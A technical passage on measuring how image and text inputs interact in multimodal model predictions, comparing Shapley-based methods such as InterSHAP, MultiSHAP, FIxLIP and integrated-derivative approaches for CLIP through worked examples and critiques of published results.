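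A set of p tokens has 2ᵖ subsets, so MM-SHAP samples only 2p + 1 of them. For 32 tokens, that is 65 out of about 4.3 billion. Sampling errors in individual values can cancel in an ordinary sum but not in a sum of absolute values, so a modality split into many unimportant pieces may look more important than it is. To limit this effect, Parcalabescu and Frank roughly match the number of patches to the length of the text, using 16 patches for most inputs.

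More sampling would not reveal the interaction. Even with exact Shapley values for the two modalities, the glass-table model and its additive counterpart have the same shares, and so does a third model that relies mostly on interaction:

| | Additive | Glass table | Mostly interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(nothing) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| v(image) | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| v(text) | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
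| v(both) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Image share | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Text share | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Second-order difference | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the last column, the photograph has no effect on its own, yet it receives a 44% share. This share reasonably measures how much the photograph matters when credit for joint effects is split evenly, but it doesn't show whether the photograph acts alone or in combination with other inputs.

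### InterSHAP for one input

Wenderoth and colleagues keep the interaction separate by using the same kind of matrix as *Explainable AI for Trees*, with one row and one column for each of M modalities. The cell for two different modalities i and j is

φᵢⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ] × [ v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other modalities. The 2 in the denominator splits the Shapley interaction index between cells ij and ji. The diagonal cell is the modality's main effect, where φᵢ is its Shapley value:

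φᵢᵢ = φᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} φᵢⱼ

The local score is the share of the matrix that lies off the diagonal, in absolute values:

I = Σ_{i≠j} |φᵢⱼ| / Σ_{i,j} |φᵢⱼ|

In the glass-table example, the two off-diagonal cells add up to 0.3 and the main effects are 0.2 and 0.3, so the score is 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 37.5%. The additive model in the table scores 0% and the mostly interactive one scores 87.5%.

The percentage does not show whether the interaction was positive or negative. If v(both) were 0.4 instead of 0.9, the interaction would be −0.2 and the score 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 28.6%. The output would have risen by only 0.3, but the denominator is 0.7 because it adds the absolute values of effects that partly cancel. The score is therefore not a share of the change in output, and the signed cells are worth reporting with it. For a whole dataset, InterSHAP averages the signed cells before taking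 absolute values, which can give a very different figure from taking absolute values first.

### Three and four modalities

Unlike EMAP in its original form, InterSHAP's formula applies to any number of modalities. Wenderoth and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two, three and four modalities of about 100 features each, and trained a small network on each dataset. In the uniqueness data one modality held all the information, in the synergy data the label required combining modalities, and in the redundancy data every modality held the same information. The dataset-wide interaction scores were:

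| | Uniqueness | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 modalities | 0.2% | 98.0% | 38.6% |
| 3 modalities | 0.6% | 88.8% | 51.9% |
| 4 modalities | 1.2% | 64.1% | 40.2% |

The uniqueness scores correctly stay near zero, but the fall in the synergy column is harder to interpret. Wenderoth and colleagues suggest two causes. First, with more than two modalities, their label is true only if exactly one hidden value is 1, so two 1s already determine the label and the remaining modalities add nothing. Second, the networks learned the task less well, with F1 scores of 94.4, 79.2 and 76.4, and a network that has not learned to combine the modalities cannot show much interaction. They concede that InterSHAP itself may also contribute to the fall.

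The score can fall below 100% even when the whole output comes from interaction. Suppose the output is 1 when three modalities are all present and 0 otherwise. The second-order difference for any pair is 0 when the third modality is absent and 1 when it is present, which averages to 0.5 and puts 0.25 in each of the six off-diagonal cells. Each Shapley value is 1/3, so each diagonal cell is 1/3 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −1/6. The score is the off-diagonal share of the total absolute value, or 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 75%. The same function with four modalities scores 67%. An index built from pairs has no cell for a three-way effect, so it spreads that effect over the pairs and then corrects the excess on the diagonal. The networks in the test could score higher than these figures because they could also learn interactions between pairs, but scores for different numbers of modalities are still not directly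 comparable.

Exact calculation also takes much more computation as modalities are added, because M modalities have 2ᴹ subsets, or 8 for three, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. The number of subsets does not depend on how many features each modality has, and Wenderoth and colleagues point out that models typically use fewer than ten modalities. DIME needs even more computation, because a grid over three modalities takes N³ runs, or a million for N = 100.

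### Counterfactual references

Replacing an image with a blank one, or a patient's notes with a random patient's, can show that a modality mattered, but not what in it mattered. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, replace each modality with an edited version of itself. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, searches for small changes to the image and text that together change the classifier's prediction. Diffusion models, which produce realistic images or text by removing noise step by step, generate candidate edits, and the classifier's scores guide the selection. The search accepts an edited pair only if the new prediction stays the same across several slightly different reconstructions of the edited image.

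The original and edited versions then supply the four values:

- v(both): original image and original text
- v(image): original image and edited text
- v(text): edited image and original text
- v(nothing): both edited

The output is the log-odds of the predicted class against all the others, so raising every logit by the same amount has no effect. From these values the method computes the Shapley–Taylor terms, which for two modalities are the separate effects, v(image) − v(nothing) and v(text) − v(nothing), and the second-order difference. They add up to v(both) − v(nothing). With the glass-table numbers they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, or 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% of the total. The first two terms equal InterSHAP's diagonal cells, and the third equals the sum of its two off-diagonal cells. For two modalities the methods therefore use the same formula, and the new part is the choice of reference.

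In one example, a model diagnosed a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray although the accompanying report ruled it out. The method attributed 86.8% of the prediction to the image, 12% to the text and 1.2% to their interaction. When the edit removed a detail related to a tube in the X-ray, the diagnosis changed to fluid around the lung. The percentages alone would not have revealed the tube's influence.

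Hasić and colleagues also trained one classifier that needed only the image, a coloured digit, and another that needed only a short text record. Their counterfactual method and InterSHAP both ranked the right modality first for all 100 inputs to each classifier. MM-SHAP did so for 97% of inputs to the text classifier but only 28% of inputs to the image classifier. For the image classifier, the counterfactual method gave 87.7% to the image, 4.9% to the text and 7.3% to the interaction, whereas a perfect explanation of a model that ignores the text would give 100% to the image. This experiment tests whether a method finds the dominant modality, so it provides little evidence about how accurately a method measures a real interaction.

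The edits are a clearer advance. When the researchers planted misleading markers in images, the regions the edits changed overlapped with the markers by 0.97 on digits and 0.84 on chest X-rays, where 1 is a perfect match. The best competing method reached 0.56 and 0.15. InterSHAP detected which predictions relied on a planted shortcut about as well as the researchers' method did. It scored 0.985 against 0.987 on digits, and both scored a perfect 1.000 on X-rays, though the test groups had no more than 15 inputs each.

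The method needs only class scores, so it also works through a commercial interface. Applied to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash on 47 dermatology cases with photographs, it attributed between 28% and 38% of the total to the interaction, depending on the length of the written description. The text's share rose from 29.8% for the shortest descriptions to 52.7% for the longest.

A serious difficulty with references of this kind is that the search may find an edit that changes only the text. The "edited" image is then the original, so v(text) equals v(both) and v(image) equals v(nothing), and the formulas assign everything to the text and nothing to the image or the interaction. The attribution therefore depends partly on which edit the search happens to find. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that their search steers text more directly than images and that this can affect the result. They average over several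 references when they have them, which helps if the references edit different things. They do not check whether an original X-ray makes sense next to an edited report. Each input takes 45 to 71 seconds on one graphics processor, so the method suits audits better than live use.

### Models trained with modalities missing

Another way to avoid strange inputs is to use a model that has learned to work without some of its modalities. *Lluna* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents one for settings where a sensor may fail or a clinic may skip a scan. It combines frozen models that each handle a single modality. One path predicts directly from the available features, and another lets the available models exchange information and adds a correction. Training includes inputs with modalities removed one at a time, and indicators mark which ones are present.

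To explain a prediction, Bai and colleagues keep one trained Lluna model fixed and run it on every subset of the modalities. They compute exact Shapley values and pair interactions for each example, but omit InterSHAP's factor of one half, so their interaction values are twice the corresponding InterSHAP cells. With audio, text and video, the interaction between audio and text is the unweighted average of two second-order differences, one with the video and one without it. Lluna learned to make the prediction v(S) from the modalities in S, whereas LXMERT never learned to answer questions about a photograph with half of its patches blacked out.

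Lluna needs at least one modality, so Bai and colleagues assign the empty subset a prediction of zero in regression tasks and equal probabilities for all answers in classification. This convention affects the interactions, because raising v(nothing) by some amount raises every interaction by the same amount with two modalities and by half as much with three.

They also explain how good the prediction is instead of the prediction itself. For classification, v(S) is the log-probability of the correct answer, and for regression it is the negative absolute error. A modality therefore gets a negative value when it moves the model away from the correct answer, which is useful for deciding whether to keep a sensor. However, the method needs labelled data, and it can show an interaction even when the model is additive. Suppose the true value is 1 and the model predicts 0 with no input, 0.6 with audio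 alone, 0.6 with text alone and 1.2 with both. The predictions are additive because each modality adds 0.6, but the values of v are −1, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.2, and their second-order difference is −0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.4. This negative interaction arises only because the two contributions together overshoot the target.

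## Interactions between image patches and words

InterSHAP can show that a photograph and a question interacted, but it treats each as a single player. MultiSHAP, by Wang and Wang, treats every image patch and every text token as a player. It estimates one interaction for each patch-token pair and stores the estimates in an interaction matrix, with patches as rows and tokens as columns.

MultiSHAP defines each cell using InterSHAP's formula for φᵢⱼ, with patches and tokens in place of modalities. The set S now runs over every combination of the remaining patches and tokens, so exact calculation is impractical. An image of 49 patches and a question of ten tokens make 59 players, which have 2⁵⁹ subsets, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁷. MultiSHAP instead estimates the grid's 490 cells from a random sample of subsets.

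### The Monte Carlo algorithm

The algorithm repeats these steps K times:

1. Draw a random set S of patches and tokens to keep, mask the rest, and run the model to get v(S).
2. Take each patch and token that are both missing from S. Run the model with only the patch put back, with only the token put back, and with both put back.
3. Compute the second-order difference and add it to the pair's cell.

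At the end, the algorithm divides each cell by the number of differences it received. That number is well below K, because step 2 skips every pair with a member already in S. If all sets are equally likely, both members of a pair are absent from S a quarter of the time, so K = 128 gives about 32 differences per cell and K = 32 gives about 8.

With 59 players and K = 128, the algorithm as written still takes about 47,000 runs per input, or about 20,000 if it stores and reuses the runs that put back a single part. It needs only a score from the model, so it can also explain a closed model that returns one.

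Wang and Wang applied MultiSHAP to three models, with each image divided into 49 patches. ViLT, a fusion model, answered questions about everyday photographs. GestaltMML diagnosed rare genetic diseases from photographs of faces and clinical text, and CLIP matched photographs with captions. On a MacBook Pro with an M2 Max chip, explaining one input took 17.5 seconds at K = 32, 37.2 seconds at K = 68 and 70.0 seconds at K = 128. They explained 500 inputs from each dataset with K = 128, which would take nearly ten hours per dataset at that speed.

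### How the sampling rule determines the index

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) writes the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices as weighted sums of second-order differences that differ only in how much weight they give to contexts of each size. MultiSHAP takes a plain average of the differences it samples, so how it samples contexts determines those weights.

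For example, suppose an input has four parts, and two of them interact only when the other two are both present. Their second-order difference is 1 in that context and 0 in the other three, where one or both of the other parts are missing.

| How contexts are drawn | Weight: no other part | Weight: one other part | Weight: both other parts | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every context equally likely (Banzhaf) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
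| Every size from 0 to 2 equally likely (Shapley) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Every size from 0 to 4 equally likely, skipping sets that contain either member of the pair | 3/5 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

Wang and Wang present their scores as Shapley interactions, but their pseudocode draws sets uniformly, which gives the Banzhaf index. Their text instead describes balancing the set sizes, which gives the Shapley index only if the sizes are balanced among sets of parts outside the pair. MultiSHAP draws each set from all the parts and uses it for every pair with no member in the set. A large set usually contains at least one member of a given pair, so the contexts that remain for that pair are mostly small. The published estimator has no weights to correct for this, so unless the code adds them, the result is the bottom row of the table.

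With 59 players, the three rules use quite different inputs. Under uniform drawing, more than 95% of contexts keep between 21 and 36 of the 57 other parts, so the scores describe how the model behaves when about half of the photograph and question is missing. The Shapley index gives about a tenth of its weight to contexts that lack five parts or fewer. The third rule keeps only a quarter of the other parts on average, which makes it the worst choice if strange inputs are a concern. The p-weighted masking of Baniecki and colleagues includes the Banzhaf rule as the case p = 0.5, and a higher p moves the contexts closer to the real input.

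*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a method for robot-control models, averages second-order differences over contexts whose sizes are evenly represented. It describes the result as a context-averaged effect rather than an estimate of the Shapley interaction index. This may be overcautious, since the average is the Shapley interaction index if context sizes are counted without the pair and all sets of a given size are equally likely.

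MultiSHAP's estimator also produces values twice as large as its definition does, because the definition has a 2 in the denominator and the estimator does not. The 2 comes from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), where, as in InterSHAP, it splits each interaction between two cells of a square matrix. MultiSHAP's grid has patches on one side and tokens on the other, so each pair appears only once. The estimator's version is therefore the sensible one for this grid, but its values need halving before they are compared with InterSHAP's cells.

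### Four totals for one input

Wang and Wang summarise each grid with four numbers:

- T, the sum of the absolute values of all cells
- S, the sum of the positive cells
- P, the sum of the negative cells with the minus signs dropped
- R = S/T, the positive share

By definition, S and P must add up to T, but in two of the table's ten examples they fall well short. In example 2, S = 23.36 and P = 27.41 add up to 50.77, but T is given as 67.78. In example 6, S = 22.21 and P = 30.87 add up to 53.08, but T is given as 67.65. Example 10 is off by only 0.90, probably because of a misprint. The reported values of R in examples 2 and 6, 0.46 and 0.42, match S/(S + P), so T is most likely the wrong value. Dividing S by the printed T would give 0.34 and 0.33.

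R compares positive interactions with negative ones but does not measure how much interaction mattered to the prediction. Unlike InterSHAP's matrix, the grid has no main effects, so a prediction that rests almost entirely on the text could have the same R as one that depends on both inputs. T does not measure this either, because it grows with the number of cells and the scale of the output. That scale is unclear in the CLIP examples. Wang and Wang define v for CLIP as a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, yet T is 96.43 for a caption of about ten tokens. The resulting average of 0.2 per cell is implausibly large for a single patch and word, which suggests that they multiplied the similarity by CLIP's constant of about 100.

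Sampling noise affects both numbers. If a cell's differences vary between contexts but average zero, the average over a sample of 32 will usually be slightly positive or negative, and T counts it either way. These errors are about as often positive as negative, so they pull R towards 0.5. All ten published examples have an R between 0.41 and 0.62, and the table gives no error ranges, so it is hard to tell how many really differ from an even split.

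### A correct answer and a wrong one

ViLT correctly answered "no" to the question "Are both dogs white?" about a photograph of one white dog and one brown dog. Negative interactions outweighed positive ones, 46.64 to 32.74, so R was 0.41. The word "white" interacted positively with the brown dog and negatively with the white dog, while "both" interacted negatively with both dogs. Wang and Wang conclude that the negative interactions helped by filtering out misleading evidence that would have supported "yes".

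The signs suggest a different interpretation. Since the answer was correct, v must be the logit for "no" under either of the paper's definitions. A negative interaction between "white" and the white dog means that together they add less to "no" than the sum of their separate contributions. This is reasonable, since a white dog is evidence for "yes", but it lowers the score of the correct answer. The positive interaction with the brown dog supports "no". The white dog might still have lowered "yes" by more than it lowered "no", which would have helped overall, but a single logit cannot show this. Explaining the difference between the "no" and "yes" logits would show whether it did.

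In the example ViLT got wrong, it called a white bottle top orange. Positive interactions outweighed negative ones, 46.48 to 28.25, and R was 0.62. The word "color" interacted strongly with orange and red labels lower down in the fridge. "Bottle" interacted with the right bottle but also with several others, and the interactions of "top" were spread over many bottles instead of concentrated on the white cap.

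Even if v is the logit for "orange", the grid shows only that the labels and the word "color" together raised the score in partly masked inputs. To test whether the labels caused the answer, one could cover them in the photograph and see whether the answer changes to "white".

### Patterns assigned after the outcome

Wang and Wang organise their case studies into four patterns. Their six question-answering examples fall into them as follows:

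| | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive interactions | Helpful: a facial diagnosis (0.54), breakfast on plates (0.57) | Misleading: the bottle top (0.62) |
| Mostly negative interactions | Helpful: the two dogs (0.41) | Harmful: another facial diagnosis (0.46), fruit on the right (0.42) |

The columns depend only on whether the model was right, and the rows only on whether R is above or below 0.5. Every prediction therefore falls into one of the four cells (barring an exact tie), so no result could have contradicted the scheme. The words "helpful" and "harmful" only restate whether the model was right. The two inputs whose totals do not add up are also the only two examples of harmful negative interactions.

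A negative score may mean redundancy or conflict. If a patch and a word each add 2 to the logit on their own but only 3 together, the interaction is −1 because both support the answer and their contributions overlap. If the patch adds 2 on its own, the word adds nothing, and together they add 1, the interaction is also −1, but because the word cancels half of the patch's effect. Wang and Wang acknowledge both possibilities, though their case studies mostly treat a negative score as suppression of evidence. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, found negative interactions between different parts of the same dog and interpreted them as redundancy, because a second part adds little to the prediction once the first is present. Individual effects would help to distinguish the two cases, but MultiSHAP's grid omits them.

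The caption examples come closer to a real test because each compares a true caption with a false one, chosen in advance, for the same photograph. For a photograph of a baby holding a banana in his right hand, R was 0.57 with the true caption and 0.47 when the caption described a watermelon in his left hand. The word "watermelon" interacted negatively with the banana. For a picture of large onions, R was 0.60 with the true caption and 0.50 when "watermelons" replaced "onions". R moved in the expected direction in both cases, but these are only two selected pairs. To show that R is useful for finding mistakes, one would have to use the grid alone to predict which answers are wrong, on inputs that weren't picked for illustration.

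### When three or more parts interact

Some questions cannot be answered from a single patch and a single word. To decide whether a red square is to the left of a blue one, a model needs the word "left" and patches from both squares. MultiSHAP can score the interaction between "left" and the red square, and between "left" and the blue square, but it has no separate score for the interaction among all three.

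The grid also leaves out pairs within one modality. Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, what a photograph showed, and it generated the answer "A dog playing with a basketball." Using their method, they found strong positive interactions between the patches showing the dog and those showing the ball. In MultiSHAP's grid, both sets of patches are rows, so no cell directly measures the interaction between them.

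The grid spreads an interaction among more than two parts over pairs, as InterSHAP does with modalities, so the larger interaction can't be recognised from the grid. Suppose a model takes two patches and two words, and returns 1 when all four are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index gives each patch-word pair 1/3. A second model adds 1/3 for every pair of parts present, including pairs of patches and pairs of words, and subtracts 1/4 for every part present. With all four parts there are six pairs, so this model also returns 6/3 − 4/4 = 1. Its grid is identical to the first model's, even though it has no interaction larger than a pair.

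The four cells also add up to 4/3, although the first model's output rises by only 1, so the values of T are not shares of that rise. The Shapley–Taylor index avoids this excess. Its pairwise version projects every larger interaction onto pairs, as Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) point out in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. In this example, it gives 1/6 to each of the six pairs. These values add up to 1, but they don't show that all four parts were necessary.

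Pair scores can miss an interaction completely. If a model returns 1 when an odd number of three parts is present and 0 otherwise, any two parts have a second-order difference of −2 without the third and +2 with it. Both the Shapley and Banzhaf indices average these values to zero. Few real models follow such an exact rule, but interactions among more than two parts do occur. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Their method found a negative interaction among four words (the two uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever"), which they take as a sign that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

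Computing scores for larger groups directly is seldom practical. The 59 players of the earlier example form 1,711 pairs, 32,509 groups of three and 455,126 groups of four. Estimates for larger groups are also noisier. Thies and colleagues prove a bound on the variance of a standard sampling estimator of Shapley interactions. The bound grows in proportion to the number of players for pairs, and to its square for groups of three. With 59 players, groups of three would therefore need about 59 times as many runs as pairs to keep the same bound. Even pairs often take too much computation at full resolution, and Kim and colleagues note that researchers often have to merge patches and tokens or restrict which pairs they consider.

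### Faster estimators on images and text

Newer methods need fewer model runs because they assume that most possible interactions are close to zero. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, writes v as a sum of terms, one for each group of parts. A term changes sign whenever a part in its group is masked or put back. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose its masks, so that the changes in the output reveal which groups have large terms. It can handle about 1,000 parts because it doesn't have to list every group. It can fail when many terms matter, and the evidence for it on images is limited to case studies such as the dog and basketball.

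SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this number by using a pattern in the interactions. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they listed the groups of parts that interacted most strongly, then removed one part from each group. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also on the list. This gives some support to pair scores, since it suggests that a strong interaction among three parts usually comes with strong interactions between two of them.

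ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains a set of decision trees to predict the output from which parts of the input were present, and extracts the interactions from the trees. Decision trees suit models whose larger interactions build on smaller ones, because the trees build interactions in the same way. On CLIP, with 60 to 85 patches and words per input, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs and in about a fifth of the time. The output in that test was CLIP's training loss over a set of examples, so the result does not carry over directly to the similarity of one photograph and one caption.

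Thies and colleagues did test single pairs. Their method, ProxySHAP, also trains decision trees on masked inputs, but then computes an interaction index exactly from the trees. The user has to specify the index, such as Shapley or Banzhaf, which removes the ambiguity in MultiSHAP's sampling. The researchers explained two versions of CLIP on 200 captioned photographs, each with about 60 to 72 players, using 1,000 to 100,000 runs. Nobody can compute the true interactions for that many players, so they compared methods by how well each explanation identified the patches and words that change the similarity most when removed or added. ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX and the regression method of Baniecki and colleagues.

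The weakness of this approach is that the interactions are exact only for the trees, so they are wrong for the model if the trees predict its output badly. Thies and colleagues offer a correction that estimates interactions in the trees' errors, but it can add more noise than it removes. On CLIP, it brought no improvement and made the computation about ten times slower. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 players, and a 49-patch image exceeds that number unless some patches are merged.

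For individual tokens, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues reduce the computation much further with Seq2SHAP, which needs two runs of a vision-language model and one pass through a small network trained to predict Shapley values. Seq2SHAP does not give interactions between pairs. In the example of 49 patches and ten tokens, a similar network for pairs would have to predict 490 values instead of 59.

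## Explaining image and text similarity in dual encoders

Scoring many image-caption pairs takes far less computation with a dual encoder such as CLIP than with a fusion model such as LXMERT, because a dual encoder encodes images and captions separately. If an explanation needs a score for every combination of 1,000 masked copies of a photograph and 1,000 masked copies of its caption, LXMERT has to run a million times. CLIP needs 2,000 encoder runs, one for each copy, and the million similarity scores are then dot products of the stored vectors.

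The dot product also shows where the interaction comes from. Write g and h for the embeddings of the photograph and the caption, and g₀ and h₀ for those of a blank image and an empty caption. Then

g·h = g₀·h₀ + (g − g₀)·h₀ + g₀·(h − h₀) + (g − g₀)·(h − h₀)

The first term is v(nothing), the next two are the separate effects of the photograph and the caption, and the last is the second-order difference. The photograph has a separate effect if it is more similar to the empty caption than a blank image is. Moeller and colleagues, however, say that dual encoders' predictions depend only on interactions, since a dot product multiplies every image coordinate by a text coordinate.

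Two main methods break the similarity down into scores for pairs of patches and words. FIxLIP, by Baniecki and colleagues, fits a formula to the similarity scores of many masked inputs. Moeller and colleagues calculate the pair scores from the derivatives of the two encoders.

### FIxLIP's fitted formula

Like MultiSHAP, FIxLIP treats every patch and text token as a player. For each set M of parts left in the input, it approximates the similarity v(M) with

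v̂(M) = e₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

where the first sum runs over the parts in M and the second over the pairs in M. The pairs include two patches or two words, which MultiSHAP's grid leaves out. An image of 49 patches with a caption of ten tokens needs one constant, 59 single terms and 1,711 pair terms.

FIxLIP looks for the values that minimise the weighted squared error

Σ_M p^|M| (1 − p)^(n − |M|) [v(M) − v̂(M)]²

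where n is the number of parts. The weight of M is the probability of keeping exactly those parts if each part has an independent chance p of staying in the input. Since 59 parts have far too many subsets to try, FIxLIP draws random masks with these probabilities and fits the formula to the resulting scores by least squares. Every masked input helps to estimate all 1,771 values at once, whereas MultiSHAP calculates separate second-order differences for each pair.

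*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) defines the weighted Banzhaf interaction index as the pair coefficient in this kind of least-squares fit, and proves that it equals the average second-order difference when each of the other parts is present with probability p. The regression therefore estimates an average of second-order differences without calculating any of them individually.

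### What p changes

When an input has 59 parts, a typical mask keeps about 18 of them at p = 0.3, 30 at p = 0.5 and 41 at p = 0.7, so a higher p keeps the masked input closer to the original.

The choice can change the scores a lot. In the earlier example with four parts, two parts interact only when the other two are both present, which happens with probability p², so the score is 0.49 at p = 0.7 but 0.09 at p = 0.3. Marichal and Mathonet also give an example in which the sign changes. The output is 1 if at least two of three parts are present, and 0 otherwise. Any two parts have a second-order difference of +1 without the third and −1 with it, which averages to 1 − 2p.

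| Pair score | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts needed | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Any two of three parts enough | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

The Shapley column is the average over all values of p from 0 to 1, as Marichal and Mathonet prove. Two correct explanations of the same caption and photograph can thus differ on whether a word and a patch support each other, so a pair score is hard to interpret unless its p is given.

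The single terms are easy to misread. In the example where all four parts are necessary, the fit at p = 0.7 gives each part a single term of −0.69, although adding a part never lowers the output. These negative terms compensate for the six pair terms of 0.49 each, which add up to 2.94, far above the true output of 1. Adding the single terms, the pair terms and the constant of 0.72 gives a prediction of 0.92 for the full input.

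Baniecki and colleagues show a similar case with a photograph of an elephant and a small bird. The word "bird" has a negative single term, although it interacts with the patch that shows the bird. They say removing the word might raise the similarity, depending on its interactions. To find what the formula predicts, one must add the word's single term to all its pair terms with the parts still present.

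### Separate masks for images and captions

FIxLIP keeps or removes each part independently, so it can draw image masks and text masks separately and combine every image mask with every text mask. With m masks of each kind, 2m encoder runs produce m² scores. Shapley interaction weights depend on the total number of parts kept, and Baniecki and colleagues note that nobody knows whether those weights can be split between the modalities in this way. They therefore used about 2.1 million scores for each weighted Banzhaf explanation but only 131,072 for each Shapley explanation, and both kinds took roughly the same time.

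In practice, they draw more masks for the modality with more parts. For 49 patches and ten tokens, their rule gives about 7,100 image masks and 300 text masks, so about 7,400 encoder runs produce the 2.1 million scores.

These scores carry less information than the same number of independent runs, because many of them share a mask. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of the fitting error is still unbiased. With m masks of each kind, its variance is between that of m² independent runs and that of m/2. This is a wide range, and the guarantee covers only the fitting error, not the individual pair scores.

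In a timing test on SigLIP-2, a newer dual encoder, using separate masks made running the model more than 20 times faster. Computing the whole explanation was only about five times faster, because FIxLIP still has to choose the masks and solve the regression.

### When there are too many pairs

The regression becomes difficult with smaller patches, since each of the 25,425 pairs in the earlier example of 196 patches and 30 tokens adds an unknown value to the fit. Baniecki and colleagues reduce the number in two ways:

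- They first calculate one score per part, which is cheap, and keep the 72 parts with the largest absolute scores. In this example that means 62 patches and ten tokens, which form 2,556 pairs.
- They keep only the 5,880 pairs of one patch and one token.

Keeping the top 72 parts can remove important interactions. If a word interacts at +5 with one patch and −5 with another, the effects can cancel in its overall score, and FIxLIP would drop the word before evaluating any pair. Keeping only the cross-modal pairs avoids this problem but ignores any overlap between neighbouring patches.

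The resulting scores can show a surprising reason for a high similarity. In one example, the strongest interaction was between "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". Baniecki and colleagues comment that the model may be right for the wrong reasons.

### Second derivatives at a single input

Derivatives avoid the need for thousands of masked inputs. MultiViz, by Liang and colleagues, finds the pixels that interact with a chosen word as follows:

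1. Calculate the derivative of the model's output with respect to each coordinate of the word's embedding.
2. Add these derivatives together to get one number.
3. Calculate the derivative of that number with respect to every pixel.
4. Highlight the pixels with the largest results, ignoring the sign.

For the word "birds" in one caption, the procedure highlighted all the birds in the photograph. It works for fusion models as well as dual encoders, and it doesn't need EMAP's averages over mismatched inputs. However, the addition in step 2 can hide an interaction. If a pixel raises the derivative for one coordinate by 3 and lowers it for another by 3, the total does not change.

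Liang and colleagues argue that second derivatives are necessary and sufficient for finding interactions. That holds for a smooth function if one averages the squared second derivative over all inputs, as their definition does. MultiViz calculates the second derivative at only one input, where it can be zero even when the model combines its modalities.

In some networks the second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), whose graph is two straight lines. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, so its output forms flat sheets joined along creases. Take the function max(0, x + y − 1), where x is 1 if a patch is present and 0 if not, and y is 1 if a word is present and 0 if not. The output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so the second-order difference is 1. But the second derivative is zero on both flat sheets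 and undefined on the crease between them.

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) replaces each ReLU with SoftPlus, log(1 + e^(βx))/β, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as β grows. The network does not need retraining. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead smooths the whole network by averaging its output over random Gaussian changes to the input, then takes second derivatives of the average.

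Smoothing does not solve the problem if the output is flat around the actual input. Janizek and colleagues describe a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. The output is saturated, so it barely changes near any of the four possible inputs, and the second derivatives there are zero. Their method, Integrated Hessians, adds up second derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual one. When the reference has both features off, the method finds the negative interaction between them when both are on.

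### Integrated derivatives for CLIP

Moeller and colleagues also follow a path from a reference input, but a dual encoder makes the calculation much simpler. Its output is a product of image and text embeddings, so the second derivative with respect to one image feature and one text feature is a product of two first derivatives. This product can be nonzero even if both encoders are piecewise linear.

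Let a be the image, b the caption, r_a a black image and r_b a sequence of padding tokens. The derivation starts from the second-order difference between the inputs and these references:

D = f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

Since f(a, b) = g(a)ᵀh(b), this is the same as

D = [g(a) − g(r_a)]ᵀ [h(b) − h(r_b)]

Each bracket is the change in an embedding between the reference and the actual input. To divide the first bracket among image features, follow a straight line from r_a to a and average the derivatives along it. For coordinate k of the embedding and feature i of the image, the average is

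Jᵃₖᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂gₖ(r_a + α(a − r_a)) / ∂xᵢ dα

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in coordinate k is then exactly Σᵢ (a − r_a)ᵢ Jᵃₖᵢ. The same steps for the caption give Jᵇₖⱼ for each text feature j. Substituting both sums into D gives one term for every pair of features:

Aᵢⱼ = (a − r_a)ᵢ × [Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ] × (b − r_b)ⱼ

D = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ

The pair terms add up to the second-order difference between the inputs and their references. Adding the terms across all features for each patch-token pair gives a grid like MultiSHAP's.

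Moeller and colleagues approximate each integral with 50 steps. Because the encoders are independent, the calculation needs 50 intermediate images and 50 intermediate captions, not all 2,500 combinations. The formula would not work for LXMERT, whose image and text features affect each other inside the network.

The pair terms add up to the full similarity only if all three scores involving a reference are near zero. Suppose CLIP's scaled similarity is 30 for the photograph and caption, 18 for the photograph with the empty caption, 17 for the black image with the caption, and 15 for both references. The pair terms add up to 30 − 18 − 17 + 15 = 10, and the other 20 points are missing from the grid. For this reason, Moeller and colleagues describe their breakdown of the similarity as approximate.

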